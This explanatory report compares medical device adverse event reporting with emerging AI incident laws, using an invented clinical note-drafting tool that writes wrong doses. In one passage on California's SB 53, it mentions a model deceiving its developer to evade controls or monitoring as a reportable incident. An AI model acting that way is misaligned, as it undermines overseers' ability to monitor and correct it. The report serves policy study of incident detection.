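# Lessons from medical device adverse event reporting for detecting AI failures

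## How medical device problems are reported

Medical device reporting is the practice of telling a regulator that a device may have hurt a patient, or has failed in a way that could hurt one. These devices include hip implants, insulin pumps, surgical robots and software that reads scans. In the United States the reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has required them from manufacturers since 1984. The agency publishes them in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience.

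Regulators want these reports because testing before a device is sold misses rare faults. A fault that harms one patient in 10,000 has about a 3% chance of showing up in a trial of 300 people. By the time a few hundred thousand patients have the device, it has harmed dozens of them, and the regulator depends on someone to report the harm.

AI policymakers face a similar difficulty. A company releases a system, thousands of organisations use it, and many of its faults appear only then. Device reporting offers several decades of experience with this problem, but mostly with products that fail visibly, such as a pump that a nurse can see has stopped. An AI system can write the wrong dose in a fluent, well-formatted sentence, and it is unclear how much of the device experience applies to such errors.

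### Who must report what

The American duties sit in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An adverse event is harm to a person, or an event that could have caused it, that may be connected with a product. Part 803 covers only some of these: deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. A malfunction is a device's failure to meet its specifications or perform as intended, and a manufacturer has to report one only if it would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury were it to happen again. The duties differ by organisation, as the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out:

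| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Events that call for urgent remedial action, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths, serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
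| Hospital or other user facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or other user facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer (FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 working days |

In the rule, "user facility" covers hospitals, nursing homes, outpatient clinics and surgical centres, but not physicians' offices. User facilities also send the FDA a yearly summary of their death and serious injury reports.

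The hospital rows list no malfunctions because Part 803 does not require hospitals to report them. If a ventilator alarm fails and a nurse catches it in time, the hospital can choose whether to tell the FDA or the manufacturer. The manufacturer must report the failure, but only once it hears of it.

According to the search page of the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, organisations must report once they have information that "reasonably suggests" that a device may have caused or contributed to the harm, so they don't have to establish the cause first.

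A manufacturer must file a five-day report when a reportable event calls for remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The FDA can also request five-day reports in writing, and the manufacturer must then send one for every later event of the same nature involving similar devices, for as long as the request specifies. Under the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a manufacturer may learn of the need for action from any information, including trend analysis. A pattern across many sites can therefore trigger the five-day deadline, provided that the manufacturer has looked for patterns and that the pattern includes at least one reportable event.

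Everyone else may report voluntarily, usually through MedWatch, an FDA programme that takes reports from health professionals, patients and caregivers (Connell, 2020). The FDA also recruits reporters through MedSun, a network that dates from 2002. More than 300 clinical facilities in the network report device problems through a secure online system, according to MedSun's July newsletter (FDA, 2026).

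### From complaint to database

Suppose an infusion pump delivers a drug too fast, the patient recovers, and a hospital engineer calls the manufacturer. That call is a complaint, which the FDA defines as any written, electronic or oral communication alleging a deficiency in a device's quality, reliability, safety or performance, among other things. The manufacturer must keep a file on the complaint and decide whether the event is reportable. The manufacturer's own staff make this decision, which is the main filter in the reporting system.

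If the event must be reported, the manufacturer completes Form 3500A. The form includes a narrative of the event, codes for the device problem and the effect on the patient, and the results of any examination of the device. The manufacturer sends it through an electronic gateway, which returns three automatic acknowledgements. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2014) explains that the third shows whether the report has entered the database or contains errors that the manufacturer must correct. The manufacturer submits later findings as supplements to the original report.

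FDA staff then review the report along with the agency's other information about the device. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* says that the agency reviews every report. A public copy appears in the database's next monthly update, without trade secrets or details that could identify a patient. Under the rule, a company can submit a report and still deny that its device contributed to the event.

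The number of reports can differ from the number of events. When a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the database holds four records of it. A single summary report can also cover many events. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study that found manufacturers have come to rely more on summary reports.

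The FDA is due to replace MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform for all the products it regulates, which it launched in March 2026. It planned to move device reports there by the end of May, but the move seems to have slipped, since The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) was still using MAUDE in mid-August. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the change affects how people search the reports but not reporting duties.

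### How the rules came about

Congress brought medical devices under systematic federal regulation with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The FDA published the first reporting rule in September 1984, which applied only to manufacturers and importers. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 extended the requirement to domestic distributors and to hospitals and other user facilities. User facilities had to report from November 1991. In 1992 Congress set a single definition of serious injury for all of these groups. The rule of December 1995, in force from July 1996, introduced the common form and established roughly the system used today. In 1997 Congress released domestic distributors from reporting and cut user facilities' summaries from two a year to one.

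For more than twenty years, the reports came by post and someone at the FDA typed them in. The 2014 rule required manufacturers and importers to file electronically. It let hospitals keep filing on paper, partly because of the cost to them and partly because they sent a "relatively low volume of reports".

The 1990 law was meant to make hospitals a source of reports in their own right, but figures for surgical robots also suggest that few reports come directly from them. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, collected 10,624 MAUDE reports on these devices from 2000 to 2013 and found that manufacturers and distributors had filed about 98% of them. This percentage understates what hospitals contribute, because a hospital normally sends a serious injury report to the manufacturer, which then files its own. Even so, the FDA learns of most device problems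 through the company that sold the device.

The European Union also puts the main duty to report on manufacturers. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a manufacturer must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days, or within 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and within 2 for a serious threat to public health. Serious incidents include those that might have led to such harm. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not individually serious, if the rise could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. This duty has no close counterpart in Part 803. Member states must encourage clinicians and patients to report, and some, including Germany, require health professionals to do so. Great Britain has applied the same deadlines since June 2025. Manufacturers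 there report to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, and clinicians and patients can report voluntarily through its Yellow Card scheme.

### Waiting for reports and going to look

All of this is passive surveillance, in which the regulator waits for people to report problems. Active surveillance means collecting data on use and outcomes whether or not anyone has complained, such as through a registry that follows every patient with a certain hip implant. The two can overlap, and some reports in MAUDE are now marked to show that the manufacturer drew them from registries, electronic health records or insurance claims.

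Analysts search either kind of data for signals, which are patterns that justify investigation but do not prove a cause. Ten reports of the same cracked connector in a month might be a signal, or they might reflect a new hospital customer whose engineer reports problems diligently.

Telling those apart usually requires knowing exposure, or how much people use the product. Exposure is the denominator that turns a count of events into a rate. MAUDE does not contain it, so Alemzadeh and colleagues had to take the number of robotic operations, about 1.75 million over the period, from the manufacturer's reports to investors. The 10,624 reports therefore come to roughly six per thousand operations.

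Interpreting trends in reports also requires knowing how many operations were performed. Between 2006 and 2013, the yearly number of reports rose about 32-fold, while the number of operations rose tenfold. Reports of injury and death stayed fairly constant from 2007 on, at about 83 per 100,000 operations, so most of the growth in reports beyond what increased use explains came from malfunctions.

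Part 803's malfunction category captures some near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but did not. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a remote patient-monitoring platform with only two reports in MAUDE. In both, the platform had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. No patient was seriously harmed, but a repeat could have killed someone, so even two reports can be important if someone reads them.

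### The scale of reporting

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*. It receives about six million for all the products it regulates, including drugs, vaccines and food. The yearly device files held 53,114 records for 2000, 304,407 for 2010 and 2,888,001 for 2025, and a copy from the middle of 2026 already had 1.41 million for that year. Each record covers one device, so a report that involves two devices counts twice. The growth is weak evidence about whether devices have become more dangerous, for the reason that the surgical robots illustrate.

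People already report many devices for giving wrong results. In openFDA, the FDA's public data service, by far the most common problem code that reporters chose between 7 June and 5 October 2026 was "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", with 250,506 entries. "Computer Software Problem" had 10,231. The people who reported wrong results presumably had something to compare them with, such as a second reading or a patient whose condition did not match the result.

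The FDA has authorised many AI devices, but they make up a tiny part of the record. Its list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year before, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. None of the listed devices used generative AI or a large language model. Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE for reports from 2010 to 2023 on AI devices cleared through 510(k), the FDA's most common route to market. They could link 943 reports to 823 devices. The FDA's files for those years hold about 16.7 million device records, so AI devices account for roughly one in 18,000.

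Such a small share could mean that AI devices are safe, that few people use them, or that their failures go unreported, and it is impossible to tell which without data on how much the devices are used. Evidence from before sale is little help. Lunde (2026) checked 1,357 AI devices against trial registries and the medical literature and found only three that makers or users had evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital.

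### Why AI policy looks to device reporting

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics how the state should govern the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), their response, has a chapter on adverse event reporting. It borrows the term from medicine and public health, and also draws on aviation, road safety and cybersecurity.

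Bommasani and colleagues mainly argue that a reporting system can pick up harms that nobody listed beforehand, whereas a regulator that writes safety rules in advance has to guess which harms to forbid. They also expect reporting to be cheap compared with other kinds of regulation, because a company bears a cost only when something goes wrong and the agency need not monitor anyone continuously. They add that shared reports would let several companies fix a weakness that their products have in common.

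Anyone who sets up a reporting system has to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must or may file one, and who can see it. Part 803 specifies all four. Like Part 803, the Californian proposal combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, requiring reports from developers and accepting them from users. It recommends starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it with experience, because overly broad criteria elsewhere have made useful reports hard to find among trivial ones. Some jurisdictions have since passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents.

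Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that reports are worthless without staff to investigate them, and they cite an estimate that ten years of compulsory cyber-incident reporting in the United States would cost billions of dollars. They also note that compliance can be poor even when reporting is compulsory, as with vaccine reactions. They mention only briefly that reporters "must be equipped to monitor for the reportable event", but for AI this condition deserves more weight than the chapter gives it. The savings they expect come from passive surveillance, which works only as well as the people present can recognise a failure. Babic and colleagues trace the device system back to hardware such as stents and hip implants, where a failure often leaves a broken part or an injured patient.

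### An invented example: the wrong dose

Suppose an AI tool drafts a clinical note after each patient visit, and the doctor reads the draft and signs it. The company that makes the tool (the developer) supplies it to 400 hospitals (the deployers), which together use it to produce 10 million notes a year.

Some drafts contain a wrong but believable drug dose, such as 50 milligrams when the doctor said 15. This is a plausible-looking failure, meaning a wrong output that a competent user would take for a correct one. At first it happens in 1 note in 2,000, but the rate rises to 1 in 1,000 after the developer updates the model.

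| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses a year, all hospitals | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Notes a year at each hospital | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Wrong doses a year at each hospital | 12.5 | 25 |
| Average gap between wrong doses at one hospital | 29 days | 15 days |

The figures are invented, with notes and errors spread evenly across the hospitals. The update adds 5,000 wrong doses a year nationwide, or nearly 14 a day. At any one hospital, it adds about one a month among some 2,000 notes, and a different doctor probably sees each error.

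Suppose that Part 803 applied to this tool. If a doctor spots the 50 and corrects it, nobody is harmed, so the hospital doesn't have to report the error, and the developer won't hear about it unless the doctor complains. If the doctor misses it, a pharmacist may still stop the prescription, and again nobody has to tell anyone outside the hospital. If the patient takes the drug and becomes seriously ill, the hospital must report within ten working days of having information that reasonably suggests that the tool contributed. To have that information, someone must first trace the illness to the dose and the dose to the draft. The developer may have all 10 million drafts on its servers, but it can't count the wrong ones because it doesn't know the correct dose in each case.

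## Which failures have to be reported

Every reporting duty has a trigger, the description of the events it covers. For American device manufacturers, the trigger is a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred. This wording fits some failures much better than others, and it is hard to apply in several ways when an AI tool writes a wrong dose.

### The device threshold

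Under Part 803, an injury is serious if it threatens life, permanently damages the body or one of its functions, or requires treatment to prevent such damage. If the note-drafting tool turns 15 milligrams of a sedative into 50 and the patient stops breathing, the injury qualifies, but a day of drowsiness would not. The device need not be faulty. The FDA includes user error, labelling and inadequate design among the ways a device can contribute to harm. According to its guidance to companies, *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), a device can function properly and still cause a serious injury.

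Malfunction reports concern harm that hasn't happened, so someone has to judge how likely it is. The FDA simplifies this by presuming that any malfunction will recur. The company then only has to judge whether a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury, where "likely" means that the chance is "not remote". A company can decide against reporting if a doctor, nurse, engineer or other qualified person reasonably concludes that a recurrence would be unlikely to cause such harm, but it must keep the reasoning on file.

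Once a malfunction has caused a death or serious injury, the agency presumes that it could do so again. The manufacturer must then report every further instance it learns of, until two years pass without another such harm or it has valid data showing that the risk is remote.

When errors are spread thinly over many sites, these rules can take a developer from reporting none of them to reporting thousands, even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose that 1 in 500 of the tool's wrong doses gets past both doctor and pharmacist and seriously injures a patient. A manager assessing one complaint might well call that chance remote, and the guidance's wording, "a recurrence of the malfunction", suggests judging a single case. But at 5,000 wrong doses a year, the tool would seriously injure about ten patients a year, and the chance of it injuring none would be about 1 in 22,000. Once someone traced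 a serious injury to the tool, the developer would have to report every wrong dose it knew of.

Software also tends to hurt people indirectly, by misleading someone who then gives the wrong treatment. *Vigilance reporting requirements*, guidance for manufacturers from the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, explicitly covers this kind of harm. It defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to" death or a serious deterioration in health, and its examples of indirect harm include misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis and inappropriate treatment. A wrong dose that a doctor signs and a patient takes easily fits this definition. The MHRA also tells manufacturers to report when in doubt.

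### The argument that many AI failures are not malfunctions

Babic and colleagues argue that the American trigger misses many AI failures because no single case reveals them. Their argument has five steps:

1. A malfunction is a failure to meet specifications or to perform as intended.
2. Many AI devices produce probabilities. A device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease also gives a 20% chance that the patient doesn't have it.
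3. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device had allowed for that outcome, so this one case can't show that it malfunctioned.
4. The 80% can be checked only across many patients with that score, about four-fifths of whom should have the disease.
5. Device reports describe individual events, so a failure that appears only across a group doesn't produce one.

They illustrate this with a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. If its scores were accurate, a group of 100 would almost always include between 72 and 88 ill patients, so 30 is far outside what chance could explain. The device is miscalibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often the disease occurs. Yet each of the 70 healthy patients, viewed alone, is consistent with the 20% chance of being healthy that the device gave, so none of their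 doctors has a reason to complain.

A few cases are enough to expose an error this large, if someone pools them. Ten of these patients would typically include three who are ill. If the device's 80% scores were accurate, fewer than one in a thousand such groups would include three or fewer ill patients. Subtler errors need much more data. Even with roughly 500 patients, there is only a four-in-five chance of noticing that a stated 80% is really 75%. Calibration alone also doesn't make a device useful. If the device had scored all 100 patients at 30%, it would have been perfectly calibrated for this group but no help in finding the ill ones.

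The weakest part of the argument is the claim that reports are only about individual events. Miscalibration can meet the FDA's definition of a malfunction, because a device's performance specifications include every claim in its labelling, and any information, including scientific facts, can suggest that a malfunction has occurred. If the labelling includes a claim that the device gives accurate probabilities, and the manufacturer finds 30 ill patients where the scores implied 80, the device has failed its specifications. The manufacturer would have to report this if scores that wrong could lead to serious harm, for example through needless surgery. But doctors and patients, who start most complaints, can't see miscalibration, and Part 803 doesn't require the manufacturer to collect the outcomes that would reveal it.

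The argument also doesn't change the injury trigger. If one of the 70 healthy patients had an operation because of the score and suffered a serious complication, the event would be reportable whether or not 80% was a reasonable estimate. Someone would still have to suspect that the score contributed.

It also doesn't apply to every AI system. Many give answers that are either right or wrong, and wrong answers do get reported when something later contradicts them. If the doctor said 15 and the draft has 50, checking the recording reveals the error. The reports that Babic and colleagues collected include many errors of this kind. About a third of the reports concern a system that identifies microbes, mostly because it named the wrong one. Another describes a heart scan analysis that missed a problem a later scan revealed. The company reported an injury, though it then traced the error to an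 analyst rather than the software.

### Drift and instability

A model can also become less accurate without anyone altering it. Drift occurs when the inputs, or how they relate to the right answer, change after deployment in a way that affects the model's accuracy. Babic and colleagues describe two forms of drift and a separate problem, instability, that can be present from the start.

In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and right answers changes. For example, if a hospital switches to a more concentrated version of a liquid medicine, "two millilitres" now means more milligrams, and a tool that learned the old conversion will write the wrong dose. In covariate shift, the relationship stays the same but the mix of inputs changes, as when the tool moves to a clinic whose doctors have accents that were rare in its training recordings. Real cases can be hard to classify. Babic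 and colleagues class a tool's move from New York to California, where the most common chronic conditions differ, as concept drift, but the mix of patients changes too.

A model is unstable if it gives very different outputs for similar cases. A stable model has what mathematicians call the Lipschitz property, which means that its outputs for any two patients differ by at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the patients. Babic and colleagues describe a skin cancer tool that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin. The tool would wrongly flag benign moles more often in paler patients, even when the medically relevant features were the same.

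Babic and colleagues conclude that manufacturers have no way to report drift under the present system. That is slightly too strong because, as with miscalibration, drift that pushes accuracy below a labelled claim is a malfunction if the manufacturer knows about it. But the report form is designed for events with a date and a particular patient, and drift has neither. Covariate shift can also go unreported for another reason. If a hospital uses a device on patients other than those specified on the label, the manufacturer may attribute the errors to the user. Under the FDA guidance, an event that results solely from user error needs no report unless it involves a death or serious injury.

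A report on one patient won't reveal instability, because detecting it takes at least two cases. But instability is easier to test for than drift, because the developer doesn't need to know the right answer. If the note-drafting tool is given the same spoken sentence twice and writes 15 the first time and 50 the second, at least one draft is wrong.

In the invented example, the developer changed the model while the doctors and their speech stayed the same, so the update is none of these. The developer knows exactly when performance might have changed and can run both versions on the same recordings. A duty to report the effects of updates would therefore be easier to meet than a duty to report drift.

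### What a wider trigger would cost

Regulators could widen what manufacturers must report. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA each quarter about significant updates to training data and substantial changes in where and how a device is used. A quarterly performance update would include checks for instability. They concede that "substantial" is vague and that inputs can shift without the manufacturer noticing. The law already lets the FDA move a manufacturer to quarterly reporting when it grants an alternative to the normal rules.

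A blunter option is to make every wrong output reportable. At the higher error rate, the note-drafting tool alone could then generate 10,000 reports a year, more than ten times the number that Babic and colleagues linked to AI devices over fourteen years. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that broader duties burden both reporters and authorities, particularly if staff must read each report. In favour of broader duties, the paper notes that some harms look trivial one at a time but are severe in total.

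Manufacturers could avoid most of this paperwork by reporting rates instead of individual events. Four reports a year, each giving the number of drafts and the estimated number of wrong doses, would show the doubling that might go unnoticed among 10,000 separate reports. Britain has a rule like this, as does the EU, which requires manufacturers to report significant rises in incidents. One of the MHRA's examples is a diagnostic test that gives significantly more false positives or false negatives than its instructions state, which is similar to the failure in the 100-patient example. But the manufacturer can report such a trend only if it knows how often the test is wrong, so the main work becomes checking outputs rather than filing reports.

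Even this trigger would not cover some problems. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. It harms nobody directly, and few people would think of reporting it. They also describe a diabetes tool that correctly gives a patient's risk as log odds, a statistical scale that most people misread. Every output is accurate, but misreading it leads to wrong diagnoses.

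### Triggers written for AI

As of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had mandatory reporting rules specifically for AI, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). New York's rules are due to start in 2027.

The EU's AI Act puts its most detailed duty on providers (developers) of high-risk systems. These are mainly AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which Annex I lists, and AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring, which are in Annex III. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident, meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

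- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines malfunctions broadly, to include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and any failure to achieve the performance stated in the technical documentation. That would cover miscalibration and both kinds of drift. But providers must report a malfunction only if it leads to one of the listed harms, and the draft lacks the American test of what would happen if the malfunction recurred. A provider whose model lost a third of its accuracy would not have to report it unless someone connected the loss to a serious harm.

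The guidance covers indirect harm, such as when an incorrect analysis of a medical image leads a physician to the wrong treatment. The European Commission would exclude incidents due to unexpected errors by users, and a developer might argue that a carelessly signed note counts as one. The imaging example suggests that relying on a wrong output isn't in itself such an error.

Even so, Article 73 probably wouldn't require a report if the note-drafting tool seriously injured a patient. If the tool is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the injury falls under the Medical Device Regulation. If it isn't a medical device, it probably isn't high-risk either, since drafting clinical notes isn't among the purposes listed in Annex III.

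The fundamental rights category does cover patterns of failure. The European Commission would limit it to significant, large-scale interference with rights, and gives the example of a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from some ethnic groups, which nobody could establish from a single case. If the note-drafting tool were a high-risk medical device, its provider might therefore have to report that it got doses wrong more often for one ethnic group, but not that it got them wrong twice as often for everyone.

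None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk systems (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, incident reporting now begins on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

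Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". As the European Commission points out, the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, so separate guidelines and a code of practice have to explain what the term means for a model.

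California's law, SB 53, covers only developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. Sidhu and colleagues list its four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

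New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold at death or serious injury to 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. At ten serious injuries a year, the note-drafting tool would have taken a decade to reach that threshold, and only if someone had counted all the injuries as one incident.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines AI incidents and hazards but doesn't require anyone to report them. Under its definitions, an "AI incident" causes harm, including harm to health that isn't serious, while an "AI hazard" could cause harm.

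The table applies these triggers to the note-drafting tool. It assumes that the tool runs on a frontier model, that the developer knows what happened, and, for the first two rows, that the tool counts as a medical device.

| Rule | Deadline | A doctor corrects a dangerous dose | A patient becomes seriously ill | The error rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable only if it amounts to a dangerous malfunction, such as a broken labelling claim |
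| British device rules | 15 days; 10 for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable as a trend if it could seriously alter the balance of risks and benefits |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Not reportable, unless it seriously affects fundamental rights on a large scale |
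| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | Probably not reportable | Possibly reportable by the model's provider | Probably not reportable |
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| OECD definitions | None | Hazard | Incident | Hazard |

The device rules cover more of these failures than the AI laws do, partly because the AI laws have other purposes. SB 53 is about catastrophes, and Article 73 leaves most medical harm to existing law. But the device rules would not cover a similar tool that drafted legal letters or tax returns.

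### Whether near misses should count

The regimes disagree most about whether a wrong dose must be reported if the doctor corrects it in time. American and British device rules both cover such near misses. The MHRA requires a manufacturer to report an incident with the potential for serious harm even if a check before use caught the problem, and the manufacturer can't avoid this duty by recommending such checks in its instructions. A doctor's review of a draft note is much like such a check. On that reading, a developer that told doctors to read every note before signing would still have to report the dangerous errors they caught.

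Legislators have mostly required reports of AI failures only when they cause actual harm, which fits poorly with early warning, one of their aims. The European Commission describes Article 73 as an early warning system for harmful patterns, yet the warning can come only after someone has died or suffered serious harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, industries with mature safety systems routinely collect reports of near misses to detect problems, but AI has no widely used equivalent. They cite Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who want mandatory reporting of near misses and of all AI incidents, however minor.

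Near misses are valuable because they are common. If 1 in 500 wrong doses seriously injures someone, the other 499 provide much the same information about the tool, and provide it sooner. The main objection to reporting near misses is that there are so many of them. The European Commission defends limiting reports to serious incidents on the grounds that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that required no action. Filtering reports is harder for an AI tool, because correcting its drafts is part of normal use. The developer's software may log a dose changed from 50 to 15, which averts a possible injury, as the same kind of edit as "tablet" changed to "capsule", which probably doesn't.

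It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues treat this as an open problem when one model causes harm across many deployments. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when they searched a public database of AI incidents for chatbot conversations that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which they estimated represented 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations. Most of that total came from a few entries that described a general problem rather than reports about named people.

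With the agreement of the MHRA, the UK's device regulator, a manufacturer can report similar incidents with a known cause as single lines in a spreadsheet, along with an analysis of the trend. Manufacturers could report near misses from an AI tool in the same way, such as wrong doses that were corrected before they reached a patient. The regulator could then count the near misses without requiring a separate investigation of each one, though the manufacturer would first have to establish the cause.

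### Systems without a single intended use

Nearly all of these triggers depend on a specification of what the product is for. The FDA judges a device against the use its maker labels or markets it for, so a glucose meter malfunctions when it misreads glucose. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable specification. Its developer may present it as able to help with almost anything without promising any particular accuracy. If a doctor uses the chatbot to draft a note from a transcript and the note gives the wrong dose, the error doesn't contradict any claim the developer made about drafting notes.

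People already use these systems in ways that would normally bring a product under device rules. Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder. They add that consumers now use general-purpose systems as health tools by default, partly because healthcare organisations have adopted AI cautiously. A developer can therefore be better off, for reporting purposes, if it claims less about its product. A company that states the accuracy of its note-drafting tool sets a standard that the tool can fail to meet, whereas a company that sells a general assistant sets no such standard.

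One way to avoid this problem is to judge a product by how people actually use it. The FDA does this to a limited extent by including any use that doctors widely prescribe in a device's essential function, even if the label doesn't mention it. The European Commission would also judge a high-risk system on its "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as its intended purpose. But almost every use of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is foreseeable, and a developer can't set an accuracy standard for all of them.

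Another way is to define the harmful output without reference to the product's purpose, as Mengesha and colleagues did. They counted harmful responses in conversations where US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. That measure applies equally to a companion app, a search engine and a general assistant. A regulator could define wrong drug doses similarly, but it would have to choose such outputs in advance. Bommasani and colleagues see an advantage in incident reporting because it can pick up harms nobody thought to list, and some of that advantage would be lost.

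## How many device problems go unreported, and why

Underreporting is the share of reportable events that never reach the body meant to receive them. The FDA can count the events reported to it, but it rarely knows how many reportable events happened, because an unreported event often leaves no other record connecting it with a device.

If E is unknown, the same number of reports can come from devices that injure very different numbers of patients. The hypothetical note-drafting tool seriously injures about ten patients a year. If people report one in ten of those injuries, the FDA gets one report a year. It would also get one report a year about a tool that seriously injured one patient a year if every injury were reported.

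Researchers estimate E by taking events from a second source, such as a survey of hospital staff, a company's complaint files or court records, and checking how many also appear in the FDA's files. The estimate is reliable only if those events are typical. Lawsuits, for example, mostly concern severe injuries, which people may report more or less often than mild ones.

### The survey behind the 1% figure

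The lowest estimate is that the FDA heard of less than 1% of device problems in American hospitals. It comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In *Medical Devices*, Chelimsky (1987) explained to a House subcommittee how the auditors reached it.

The GAO sent questionnaires to 2,038 community hospitals with at least 50 beds, and 81% returned at least one. It asked about ten devices that experts expected to cause trouble, including infusion pumps, heart valves and anaesthesia machines. Staff who had experienced a significant problem in 1984 then received a longer questionnaire about what they had done. If they had told an outside organisation, the auditors contacted it and followed the report from one organisation to the next until it reached the FDA or went no further.

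Scaled up to all such hospitals, with one problem per hospital, the answers implied 1,175 problems, give or take 115.

| How far the problem got | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Hospital staff identified it | 100% |
| Staff told someone outside the hospital | 51% |
| The manufacturer had it in its central files | 12% |
| The FDA had it in its files | Less than 1% |

Hospitals told no one outside about roughly half the problems, and many of the reports they did make were not passed on. They made 83% of their outside reports orally. More than half of the reports sent through manufacturers went only to a regional office, which may not have told headquarters. Some reports went to independent distributors, which at the time had no duty to pass them on. Organisations that monitored devices independently received about 8% of the hospitals' reports and forwarded none to the FDA.

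Staff were less likely to report a problem externally when a patient had been injured, and they did not externally report the one problem associated with a death.

The 1% figure is a poor guide to reporting today. It describes 1984, before manufacturers had to report problems and seven years before hospitals had to. The GAO deliberately chose troublesome devices, and it counted minor problems that would not be reportable even now. Only 9% of the problems involved an injury, and 37% had the potential for serious injury or death. Chelimsky also accepted that the FDA doesn't need to hear of every problem to act. But the survey is unusual in showing where reports were lost, and more were lost at the hospital than at any other stage.

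### What later audits found

Mandatory reporting raised the number of reports the FDA received from about 2,500 a year to about 18,000, Bowsher (1989) told Congress in *Medical Devices*. Yet in any given year only a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so. The agency couldn't tell which of the others had no problems to report, which were negligent and which had never heard of the rule. When it inspected some manufacturers, about a third didn't know they had to report. The FDA hadn't chosen them at random, so the proportion among all manufacturers may have been different.

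GAO's *Medical Devices* (1990) also examines one company's complaint files for a home apnea monitor, which sounds an alarm when a patient stops breathing. Between 1983 and 1989 the manufacturer, Aequitron, recorded 70 complaints that alleged a death, but it sent the FDA only seven death reports. Some of the complaints may have predated the reporting rule, and a company might not have to report a death if it found that the patient wasn't connected to the monitor or that the alarm had worked. When the FDA checked a sample of the files, it found ten complaints that Aequitron should have reported, four of which alleged a death. After the FDA intervened, the company also reported 144 confirmed alarm failures. The rule had been in force for nearly four years before an inspection uncovered the problem.

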